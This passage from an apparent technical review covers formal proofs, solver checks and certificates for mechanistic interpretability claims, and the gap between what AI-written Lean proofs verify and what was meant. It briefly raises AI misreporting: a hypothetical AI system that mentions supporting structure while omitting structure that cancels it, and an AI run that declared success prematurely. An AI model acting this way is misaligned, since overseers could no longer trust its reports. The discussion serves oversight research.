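Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on a layer of 512 neurons in networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 and 30 give 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what went into this layer and what came out, but not how the neurons got from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve:

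$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\Big(0,\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, whose width and position come from the weights, and together the rectangles roughly fill the area under the curve.

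The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the top of a rectangle can differ from the curve by at most twice the horizontal distance from the point where they meet. This limit depends only on the rectangles, not on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one short calculation from the weights bounds the error for every input.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the calculated bound on the error was between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's average size, depending on $k$, while the true error was between 3 and 5 per cent. A bound below 100 per cent counts as non-vacuous, but one more than ten times the true error is a weak guarantee. Yip and colleagues traced part of the difference to overlaps between rectangles, which partly cancel the gaps next to them. They had no efficient way to prove how much cancels.

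### Compounding structureless noise

Gross and colleagues met the same difficulty in the attention head. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and almost all of it follows a simple pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores. The rest is small and looks like random noise. Simplifying each matrix separately and bounding the four leftovers takes less computation, but the proof then has to allow for the worst way the leftovers could combine. In Gross and colleagues' slides for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the exact calculation puts one measure of the combined error at about 1.8. The method that takes the least computation can only show that it is below about 97, a bound too loose to prove anything about accuracy.

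A simple sum shows why the gap is so large. If we add 10,000 numbers, each either 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total will usually be within about 1 of zero. If we know only that each number is between −0.01 and 0.01, we have to allow for a total as large as 100. We could find the true total by multiplying out the matrices, but the short proof is meant to avoid that work.

The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general form of the bound. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error before layer $l$, the layer can magnify a difference by a factor of at most $K_l$, and its own simplification adds an error of at most $\delta_l$, then

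$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

If each layer can triple the incoming error and add 0.01, the bound on the error is 0.01 after one layer and 3.64 after six. Real errors usually point in different directions and rarely grow this fast, but a proof must include a reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues speculate that often no short, human-readable reason exists.

Gross suggested two remedies in his interview with Filan. Researchers could train the network a little further to suppress noise that does nothing. That won't work for noise from components that do something important elsewhere, so researchers could also try to replace arrangements that happen to work on average with systematic ones that are easier to verify. Gross had not yet found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle. Researchers can also make narrower claims, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues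 (2026) do in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they certify findings about attention only for inputs within a limited distance of one example.

The newest compact-proofs work tries to remove another bottleneck, the need to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to re-express the activations in many layers at once as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. The proof calculates how well the model would perform if the crosscoder's description were perfect, then bounds the difference from the real model layer by layer. The same procedure could then work for any model that has a crosscoder.

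*Interactions between crosscoder features* tests this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The bounds are vacuous for the whole model but not within single MLP layers. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron at the same time. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the strongest feature's share of a typical neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent, while reconstructing the activations almost as accurately. This makes the proof easier, but nobody has yet obtained a useful bound on a whole language model this way.

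### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work of Gross and colleagues, but thinks that guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the compact proofs in 2024, argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question.

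Showing that something has no hidden structure is hard in mathematics too. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros. Mathematicians expect it because of an informal argument that each digit should appear equally often if there is no pattern.

ARC wants to use this kind of reasoning for neural networks. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The estimate changes if someone points out more. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that one neuron detects early signs of a curve and feeds another that detects complete curves, they assume that no third neuron cancels the connection unless someone finds one.

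For the Max-of-K networks, ARC wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the resulting accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

### Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation has no proof length or bound, so ARC needed another way to measure its quality. Surprise accounting asks how surprising the behaviour still is once we have the explanation, and adds how surprising the explanation itself is:

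total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

It measures both in bits. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs.

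| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, which gives 256 bits.

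An OR gate outputs "true" unless both inputs are false, so it outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Each "true" output has a surprise of $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 0.415 bits, and 256 of them total 106.25 bits. The explanation takes one bit to specify, because the gate could have been an AND.

The third row compares matching points in the two halves. At the eight points where inputs enter the circuit, a NOT gate appears in one half exactly when it is missing from the other. At the seven later points, a NOT gate appears in both halves or in neither. Recording these 15 coincidences adds 15 bits. They make the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of "true" from 75 to 78.125 per cent. This saves about 15 bits, so the total barely changes.

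The last pattern is that every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa. Describing the seven pairs takes 7 more bits. By a rule of logic, "not (*p* and *q*)" means the same as "(not *p*) or (not *q*)", so the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One of them must therefore be true, and the last gate always outputs "true". This explains all of the behaviour, and the total falls to 23 bits.

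ARC's author had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then negating it, so there was no further structure to find. If an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A lookup table can therefore be an acceptable explanation of how a network recalls facts, as long as nobody can find an explanation with less surprise.

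### What is lost without proof

Only the last explanation in the table is a proof. The second would apply equally to a circuit that ended in an OR gate and output "false" on one of the 256 inputs. If that input were the dangerous one, someone relying on the explanation would not know. The estimate may still be the best available, but it doesn't prove the claim or bound the chance of error.

The loss is greater when the explanation comes from an AI system that is trying to get its claim accepted. An incomplete proof fails, but a heuristic estimate depends on which structure someone has pointed out, so the system could mention a component that supports its claim and omit another that cancels it. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly for structure, ideally while the model is being trained, which would make the quality of the search part of the trusted base.

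ARC's later results are mixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models produce outputs too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. One family of methods fitted a simple probability distribution to the model's activations, in the spirit of a heuristic explanation. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than methods that search for inputs likely to produce the output.

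*A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by ARC's Eric Neyman, proposes something closer to a certificate. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits without losing information. In some of these circuits, no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. We would expect a random circuit to have about $2^n$ such inputs, so if a circuit has none, there is probably a reason. Neyman conjectures that every such circuit has a reasonably short explanation that a fast checker would accept, and that for 99 per cent of random circuits the checker would accept nothing. The checker could wrongly accept explanations for some of the remaining 1 per cent, so it would not be sound, but such errors would be rare among random circuits. The conjecture is unproven, and it is about circuits rather than trained networks.

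### Provably safe AI

Other researchers think that proof is the only reliable basis for trusting powerful AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should run powerful AI only if it provably meets human-specified requirements. As in proof-carrying code, an AI system too complicated for anyone to understand could supply a program with a proof, and a small checker would accept or reject them.

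Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect people to prove much about large neural networks directly, so they propose using interpretability to extract what a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code and verifying the code. In 2024 a group that included Tegmark did the extraction and rewriting for very small recurrent networks, turning 32 of 62 into working programs. If this scaled up, it would avoid the noise problem, because the proof would be about the new program, which would replace the noisy network. But the program would have to keep the network's abilities, and nobody knows whether most of what a large language model does can be written as code that a person or a verifier could handle.

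Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people worry about are physical. Proving that an AI system will never cause a certain harm would require an accurate model of the relevant part of the world, including human bodies and behaviour, and detailed measurements of its current state. Dickson doubts that either will be available for the most serious threats, and doesn't expect advances in AI to supply them soon enough. This is Fetzer's argument on a larger scale, and Barwise's reply works less well here because nobody has a model of a society comparable to an engineer's model of a bridge.

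Both positions can be right about different claims. A network's weights and the lists of numbers it might receive are exact data, so Dickson's objection hardly affects a theorem about Max-of-K. Noise limits such theorems, but a better method of proof might overcome it. A claim that a model will never help anyone build a weapon also faces the noise problem, but it needs a definition of "help" too, which no advance in proof techniques will provide.

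## Circuits and replacement networks checked by solvers

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. Researchers have begun to use automatic neural network verifiers and other solvers to check claims about circuits and about the simpler networks that stand in for parts of a model.

### Agreement over a whole region

A circuit that matches its network on a sample of inputs may stop matching between them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore ask for agreement over a continuous region, such as every image close to one of a few given images. They call a circuit input-robust if

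$$\|f_C(z \mid \text{rest}=\alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \text{ in the region.}$$

Here $f_G$ is the network, and $f_C$ is the circuit with every component outside it fixed at the values $\alpha$. The tolerance $\delta$ limits how far the two outputs may differ.

A verifier takes one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ over a region of inputs. Suppose a network outputs $\max(0,x) + 3\max(0,x-1)$, and someone claims that the first term alone is the circuit. The two agree exactly on the inputs 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. If the region includes everything within 0.1 of those inputs, the difference reaches 0.3 at $x = 1.1$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the verifier would reject the claim and could return 1.1 as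 a counterexample. With $\delta = 0.5$, it would prove the claim, because the difference never exceeds 0.3 in the region.

The choice of $\alpha$ is a weak point, since fixing the other components at zero may put the network in a state it never normally reaches. A patching-robust circuit has to stay within the tolerance for every set of values the outside components could take on any input in the region. To check this, the joined network takes two inputs, one for the circuit and one that supplies the outside activations. The check amounts to resampling the outside activations from every input in the region at once.

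Hadad and colleagues tested both properties on image classifiers from the verification literature. The components were single neurons for the handwritten digits and filters for the other datasets. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each dataset, the researchers searched for circuits twice, once with a test on sampled inputs and once with a verifier's proof of input robustness.

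| Dataset | Circuits from samples that held over the region | Average size, from samples | Average size, verified | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (real-world images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

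All the verified circuits held, by construction, and they were at most about three components larger than those found by sampling. The sampling method took less than a second, so the guarantee required at least a few thousand times as much computation. The results for patching robustness were similar. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages held, and the verified search took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

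Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Readers of their results also have to trust the verifier or rerun it, unless it produces a proof that a separate program can check. Verification shows only that certain filters are enough to reproduce the output, not what any filter detects.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

As in causal scrubbing, a claim that includes the whole network passes automatically. The circuit also has to be small, and Hadad and colleagues show with a toy example that "as small as possible" has at least four meanings. Their toy network reads two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has six components:

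- $v_1 = x_2$
- $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$
- $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$
- $v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines all six components with $\oplus$. Any bit combined with itself gives 0, so the pairs cancel and the output is always $x_2$.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
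| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components works | $v_1$ |

In the second example, $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, so both can be removed together. Removing one component at a time would miss this and make the circuit look minimal. The third and fourth examples share no components, yet each reproduces the output exactly. An AI agent could truthfully report either one as a minimal circuit, and the reader's explanation of the network would depend on which one it reported.

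The usual search goes through the components in order and drops each one that the circuit can do without. One pass guarantees very little, and repeated passes guarantee only local minimality. The search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. The toy test isn't monotonic, since $v_1$ passes but $v_1$ with $v_2$ fails. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test of both kinds of robustness is monotonic if the region for the outside activations contains the region for the inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in it also counts as possible.

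One way to find the smallest circuit is to look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every working circuit needs at least one. If the blocking sets are {A, B} and {B, C}, the smallest choice is B alone, because B is in both. Searching only for blocking sets of up to three components still gives a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some runs the simple search had already found a circuit of that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

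### A circuit that had to be built

A language model is harder to check because attention multiplies one set of unknown quantities by another, and solvers handle such products badly. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses two narrow tasks: choosing between single and double closing quotation marks, and choosing between square and curly closing brackets. A circuit must have four properties over a declared list of prompts.

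1. Equivalence: on every prompt, the circuit prefers the same one of the two candidates as a short reference program.
2. Invariance: prompts that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task get the same answer.
3. Necessity: for every connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which removing it changes the answer.
4. Robustness: the answer stays the same if every number in the circuit's final list of activations shifts by up to some amount $\epsilon$.

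A computer can settle the first three by checking every item on the list. The fourth covers infinitely many cases, but in a network without a final normalisation step it reduces to one division per prompt. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the final activations. If the right candidate leads the other by 3 points and the absolute differences between their weights add up to 150, shifting every activation by up to 3/150, or 0.02, cannot reverse their order.

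In a network of about 8,000 parameters, Somani verified all four properties for both tasks, with circuits of three and six connections. Moving to the size of GPT-2 small required changing the network. Somani trained a version with piecewise-linear attention weights and neurons, then removed all 25 normalisation steps. Together, these changes raised the prediction loss from 3.134 to 3.206.

Somani first tried to extract circuits from this network the way other researchers do. In each round, Somani chose a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it once on new prompts, which were then added to the selection set for the next round.

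| Prompts for choosing the circuit | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit right on | Bracket circuit right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The last bracket circuit got every prompt right, but it had 340 connections and kept all 144 of the network's attention heads. The two tasks require the same operation, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference comes from how this network happens to distribute the work. A circuit that includes every head is exact only in the trivial sense that the whole network is.

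Somani therefore built a circuit for the quote task by replacing two attention heads with short programs that decide where to attend from the words and their positions. The model then needed further training to restore its accuracy. After Somani retrained the whole model, it gave the right answers without using the programs, and removing both of them changed nothing. This was partly because the original network depended little on the two heads for this task. Before any retraining, it still got 1,256 of 1,280 prompts right with them removed.

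The second attempt froze every parameter except the weights through which the programs read and write activations. Those weights have no effect once the programs are removed, so training could not create a new way around them. The resulting model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly. The final circuit has three connections, which run from the input embedding to the first MLP layer, from that layer to one program head, and from that head to the answer scores. Verifying all four properties took 66.61 seconds, whereas the older encoding took about 494 seconds just to write out one prompt. The program's choice is fixed for a given prompt, so the check needs only exact arithmetic with fractions, not a search. Each connection was necessary for 640 of the prompts, and every answer withstood shifts of at least 0.015.

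Somani notes that the verification applies to a modified model and uses the same 1,280 prompts that guided its construction. A solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Somani also concedes that running the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to establish equivalence. "Necessary" refers only to the circuit in isolation. The full model still answers 1,256 of the prompts (98 per cent) correctly without the program heads, so the certificate does not show that the full model needs those heads to close quotations.

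Solvers can also test explanations of unmodified networks. In a separate experiment, Somani had a program that matched a quote circuit on every example in its dataset. The solver compared the program with a small network trained to imitate the circuit, over a wider set of inputs, and found a three-symbol sequence on which the program chose the wrong quotation mark.

### Stand-in networks and reworded sentences

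The crosscoder in the newest compact-proofs work is one kind of replacement network. Researchers often describe large language models in terms of the features of such networks, because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds one layer's activations from a few active features out of thousands, and a transcoder does the same for the output of an MLP layer. Claims about these features apply to the model only to the extent that the replacement network matches it.

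Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined how features respond to rewording. They made variants of Wikipedia sentences by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before a target word, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the activations at the target word for every variant and computed the smallest box that contained them. They then ran an automated search of the box for the point that changed the 20 strongest features the most.

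For the sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, the average overlap with the original features was 0.37 after single-word changes and 0.13 after full rephrasing, or about 11 and 5 of the 20 features. The overlap was higher for the autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, at 0.78 and 0.54, or roughly 18 and 14 features.

These figures describe the worst point in a box. That point can combine the activations of different variants, so there may be no actual sentence that produces it. The same is true of Ladner and Althoff's opening example, a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features had biological labels, and the search found a point in the box around "someone" and its synonym "somebody" where all four disappeared. So the example shows that the features are fragile close to real activations, but not that changing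 "someone" to "somebody" would deceive a safety auditor. The model is also fragile, since it changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of the single-word variants, and a faithful replacement network should reflect that.

Stability doesn't ensure that the stand-in matches the model. A stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would be stable whatever the model did. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the gap, the largest difference in any coordinate between the stand-in's output and the model's. As with Hadad and colleagues' circuits, they join the two networks and run a verifier on the difference. The verifier carries the whole box through the calculation and replaces each curved function with a straight band that contains it. The final set therefore includes every difference that could occur, which gives an upper limit on the gap. The automated search finds an actual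 difference, which gives a lower limit.

For an early layer of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the median gap was between 0.055 and 0.225 after single-word changes and between 0.187 and 1.935 after full rephrasing. The gap widened in later layers for every model tested. Because both the lower and upper limits rose, a loose verifier cannot fully explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the size of the verifier's final set, which cut the certified gap by about 90 per cent and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. The guarantee was still weak. For the median sentence, the certificate allowed an error of about 50 in some coordinate, although the box typically extended only 0.7 in each direction. For a quarter of the sentences, the certified limit was above 800. The verifier could guarantee that two or three of the 20 strongest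 features would stay among the strongest.

Each certificate covers one layer and one box. To combine them into a guarantee for the whole model, every possible output of one layer has to fit inside the next layer's box. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the boxes are about five times too small. The check takes about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop, so tightness is a bigger obstacle than computing time.

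### A valid certificate that explains nothing

*BlockCert* applies certificates to larger units, the blocks of a language model, each made up of an attention layer and an MLP layer. For each block, it produces a replacement and a certificate file that lists the prompts, the replacement's errors on them, and digital fingerprints of the weights. Anyone can run a short program that recomputes the errors and compares the fingerprints. In the main experiments, a block passes if its replacement reproduces the activations almost exactly for at least 94 per cent of tokens, and if swapping it in hardly affects the tokens that account for at least 90 per cent of the model's loss.

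The method worked on blocks from GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 3B. A version of TinyLlama made entirely of replacement blocks matched the original's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to within 0.00006 on ten test prompts. But the replacement blocks copy the original weights directly, so the only errors come from numerical differences between two programs that run the same calculation.

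*BlockCert* also includes a theorem, checked in Lean, in which errors compound from block to block as they do in the crosscoder bound. It assumes that the replacement for block $i$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_i$ and that block $j$ magnifies differences by a factor of at most $L_j$. The proof is sound, but both conditions must hold for every input. In the experiments, $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest error observed on the ten prompts (251 tokens in total). The estimates of $L_j$, which partly rest on bounds that hold only in a limited region, run from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five blocks reported. If all 21 blocks after the first had the smallest of those factors, the first block's error of 0.002 could grow to more than $10^{106}$. The largest error observed was about 2.1. Lean has therefore checked that the bound follows from the two conditions, but only measurements support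 the conditions. The paper acknowledges this and describes its certificates as "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries".

The fingerprints match, the numbers can be reproduced and the theorem is true. But a copy would pass for any network, even one with random weights, so the certificate gives a recipient no reason to prefer one account of the mechanism to another. The paper acknowledges that working out what the weights mean is a separate task.

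A certificate for a mechanism claim therefore needs to include something that could be false. Somani's reference program meets this requirement because a circuit that followed a different rule would give a different output on some prompt. The certificate also has to penalise size, through minimality or the length of a compact proof, since otherwise the whole network always qualifies. If it relies on a theorem, it should include evidence the checker can verify that the theorem's conditions hold over the same domain as the conclusion. A recipient could test the first requirement by running the checker on a second network known to work differently, and if the same claim passes for both, the certificate isn't about the mechanism.

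*BlockCert*'s fingerprints are still worth copying because they tie a certificate to one exact set of weights. This helps establish whether the checked network is the one people use.

### What people reviewed when an AI system proved the theorems

Lean can do more when the claim is about what a type of component can compute with any weights. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) studied a network with a single attention layer that reads a row of bits and answers yes or no, and asked how many heads it needs to compute a given function exactly. The question came from a trained network in which the outputs of single heads only weakly indicated whether a number was odd or even, but the heads together indicated it almost perfectly.

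The central theorem concerns the score that decides the answer. With $H$ heads, the score always has the form

$$S(x) = c + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{A_h\cdot x + b_h}{C_h\cdot x + d_h},$$

in which every denominator is positive, because it is a sum of attention weights before they are scaled to add up to one. With one head, multiplying through by the denominator leaves the sign of the score unchanged and turns it into a linear expression $L$. Suppose that one head could tell whether exactly one of two bits is 1. Then $L(0,1)$ and $L(1,0)$ would have to be positive, while $L(0,0)$ and $L(1,1)$ would not. But for any linear expression, $L(0,1) + L(1,0) = L(0,0) + L(1,1)$, so this is impossible.

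More generally, if the answer depends only on how many bits are 1, the number of heads required equals the number of times the answer changes as that count rises from zero. A majority vote needs one head, and deciding whether the number of 1s among ten bits is odd or even needs ten. If an AI agent claimed that a single head made the odd-or-even decision in such a network, a recipient could reject the claim without looking at the weights.

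GPT-5.6 Sol found the main theorems and their proofs in about nine and a half hours, with web search disabled and no human input during the run. It then wrote the Lean version in 22 minutes. People did the following work.

- Before the run, they defined the question and the model exactly, which took considerable effort, and adapted a long prompt. With a bare goal, the system had stopped early and declared success.
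- Afterwards they chose which theorems to report. A Lean expert compared each formal statement with the claim in ordinary language, and the team reorganised the code so that others could read it.
- They asked for an example in which a simpler lower limit on the number of heads is too low. The system first found one with 128 bits and, after further requests, one with ten.

The search log contains 949 tool calls, long stretches of stalled work and a wrong explanation that the system repeated before correcting it. Nobody had to follow the search, and its flaws don't affect the theorems if the kernel checked the proofs correctly. The team used Lean 4.31.0, one of the versions affected by the bug that Trail of Bits later described, and left Comparator to future work. There is no sign that the system exploited a flaw, and two other groups independently proved overlapping results. But rechecking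 the files with a newer version and a second kernel would take little work.

The theorems assume exact arithmetic and networks of unlimited width, without MLP layers or normalisation. Viswanathan and colleagues present the theorems as a reference point for experiments on trained networks and make no claim about any particular network.

### Sizes reached and properties lost

Premise 4 requires a practical check, and one already exists for small image classifiers. It covers a continuous region, applies to the original network and takes between a few minutes and an hour and a half.

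Researchers have so far had to compromise when checking larger networks. Somani obtained exact results at the size of GPT-2 small by modifying the model and restricting the domain to a list of prompts. Ladner and Althoff kept the original models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, but their guarantees apply to single layers and are usually too loose to ensure that the features people interpret are preserved. *BlockCert* reaches three billion parameters by measuring errors instead of proving limits on them. No solver has yet verified an account of a mechanism in an unmodified language model over a domain too large to list.

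Some of this will improve as verifiers do. Developers could also train models that are easier to verify. Somani's loss figures suggest that this may reduce quality only modestly, though they come from one small model and two very simple tasks. Until then, anyone who wants a checkable claim about an ordinary language model has to rely mainly on statistical certificates like those of He and colleagues. These cover larger unmodified models than the solver-checked work does, but they only establish how often an intervention succeeds.

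## When the statement checked is not the claim that was meant

Any formal check involves an intended claim, a formal statement written to express it, and a program's verdict on that statement. Eigner and colleagues point out that this leaves two gaps, one between the claim and the statement and one between the statement and the verdict. A sound checker closes the second gap but has no access to what the author meant, so a correct verdict can still be about a different claim.

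Mathematicians ran into this problem on a large scale in 2026, when AI systems began to write theorems, proofs and formal translations all at once.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model. There were 722 manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, so some reports give the total as 719. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

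Eigner and colleagues quote OpenAI's repository as holding 719 manuscripts in 372 families of results, with Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results. OpenAI warns there that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so these manuscripts are the ones it selected.

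For the results with Lean proofs, a reader can skip most of the text. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how this worked for a smaller release in August. One file listed the twelve main results, with the name and location of each formal statement and the axioms its proof used. Anyone checking the translation therefore had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The review status in the file was "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun. OpenAI took responsibility in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* for the correctness of the manuscripts and formal proofs, although an AI system had generated the arguments.

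If the twelve statements correctly express the intended theorems, those theorems are true. But someone who reads the 249 pages also wants to know whether the argument there is right, and the Lean proof may follow a different argument.

### A proof by another route

In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), the proof shows that a fluid with an external force acting on it can develop a singularity, where the solution breaks down, in finite time. Whether this can happen without an external force is a separate question, so a headline saying that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes" would claim more than the theorem proves.

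OpenAI published a long paper with a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared two passages in the paper with their Lean counterparts and found differences in both.

One is a lemma about the equation $N\varphi = F$, where $N$ is a derivative in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus. $N^{-1}F$ is the solution with average zero, and $\|G\|_{C^r}$ is the largest value that $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches. The paper and the Lean code bound the solution differently:

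$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \ \text{(paper)}, \qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}} \ \text{(Lean)}.$$

The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of $F$. Both proofs sum a series with one term for each frequency $k$, a pair of whole numbers. Solving the equation weakens the decay of the terms by one power of $|k|$, so with four extra derivatives the terms shrink like $1/|k|^3$, and their sum is finite. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that requires terms shrinking like $1/|k|^4$, so it needs a fifth derivative.

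The other passage bounds an integral involving pressure. The paper's bound uses only a local measure of the difference between two velocity fields. The Lean bound also depends on how fast that difference varies in space, and comes from a different chain of inequalities. Neither bound clearly implies the other.

These findings are narrower than the title suggests. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The series in the paper's version of the lemma does converge, so the mismatch gives no reason to think the paper's bound is false, but Lean's check doesn't cover that version.

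This happens because the AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and any valid proof will do. To show this, Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to translate a faulty argument into Lean. The theorem was that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and the argument relied on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1, so the argument fails. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would think it had confirmed the original argument.

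A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can accept a different proof from the one intended. For some claims about mechanisms, though, changing the proof removes the claim. The theorem in a compact proof gives only a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and the mechanism appears only in the argument for that bound. Suppose someone asks an AI system to formalise the argument that the two-number network is accurate because its head copies the larger number. The system could return a proof that runs the network on all 4,096 inputs. Lean would accept it and the theorem would be true, but nobody would have checked whether the copying explains the accuracy. The recipient therefore has to put the mechanism into the formal statement or limit the proof's length enough to rule out brute force.

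### Why no translator is always right

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. In their example, a textbook lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients as $p_0, p_1, p_2$ and so on. It defines $n_e$ as the smallest $n$ for which $p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers, sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$, and states that $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

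The algebra is trivial, but the remark is meaningful only if $n_e$ exists. For the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$, it does not, because $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$ is a solution for every $n$. There is therefore no $r_e$ either, and a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the remark.

An unfaithful translation can easily pass Lean's check. Lean has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. If the translation uses it, $n_e$ becomes 0 and $r_e$ becomes 1, and Lean accepts that $2^2 = 1 + 2 + 1$. The formal statement is true, but it is about a number that the textbook never defined.

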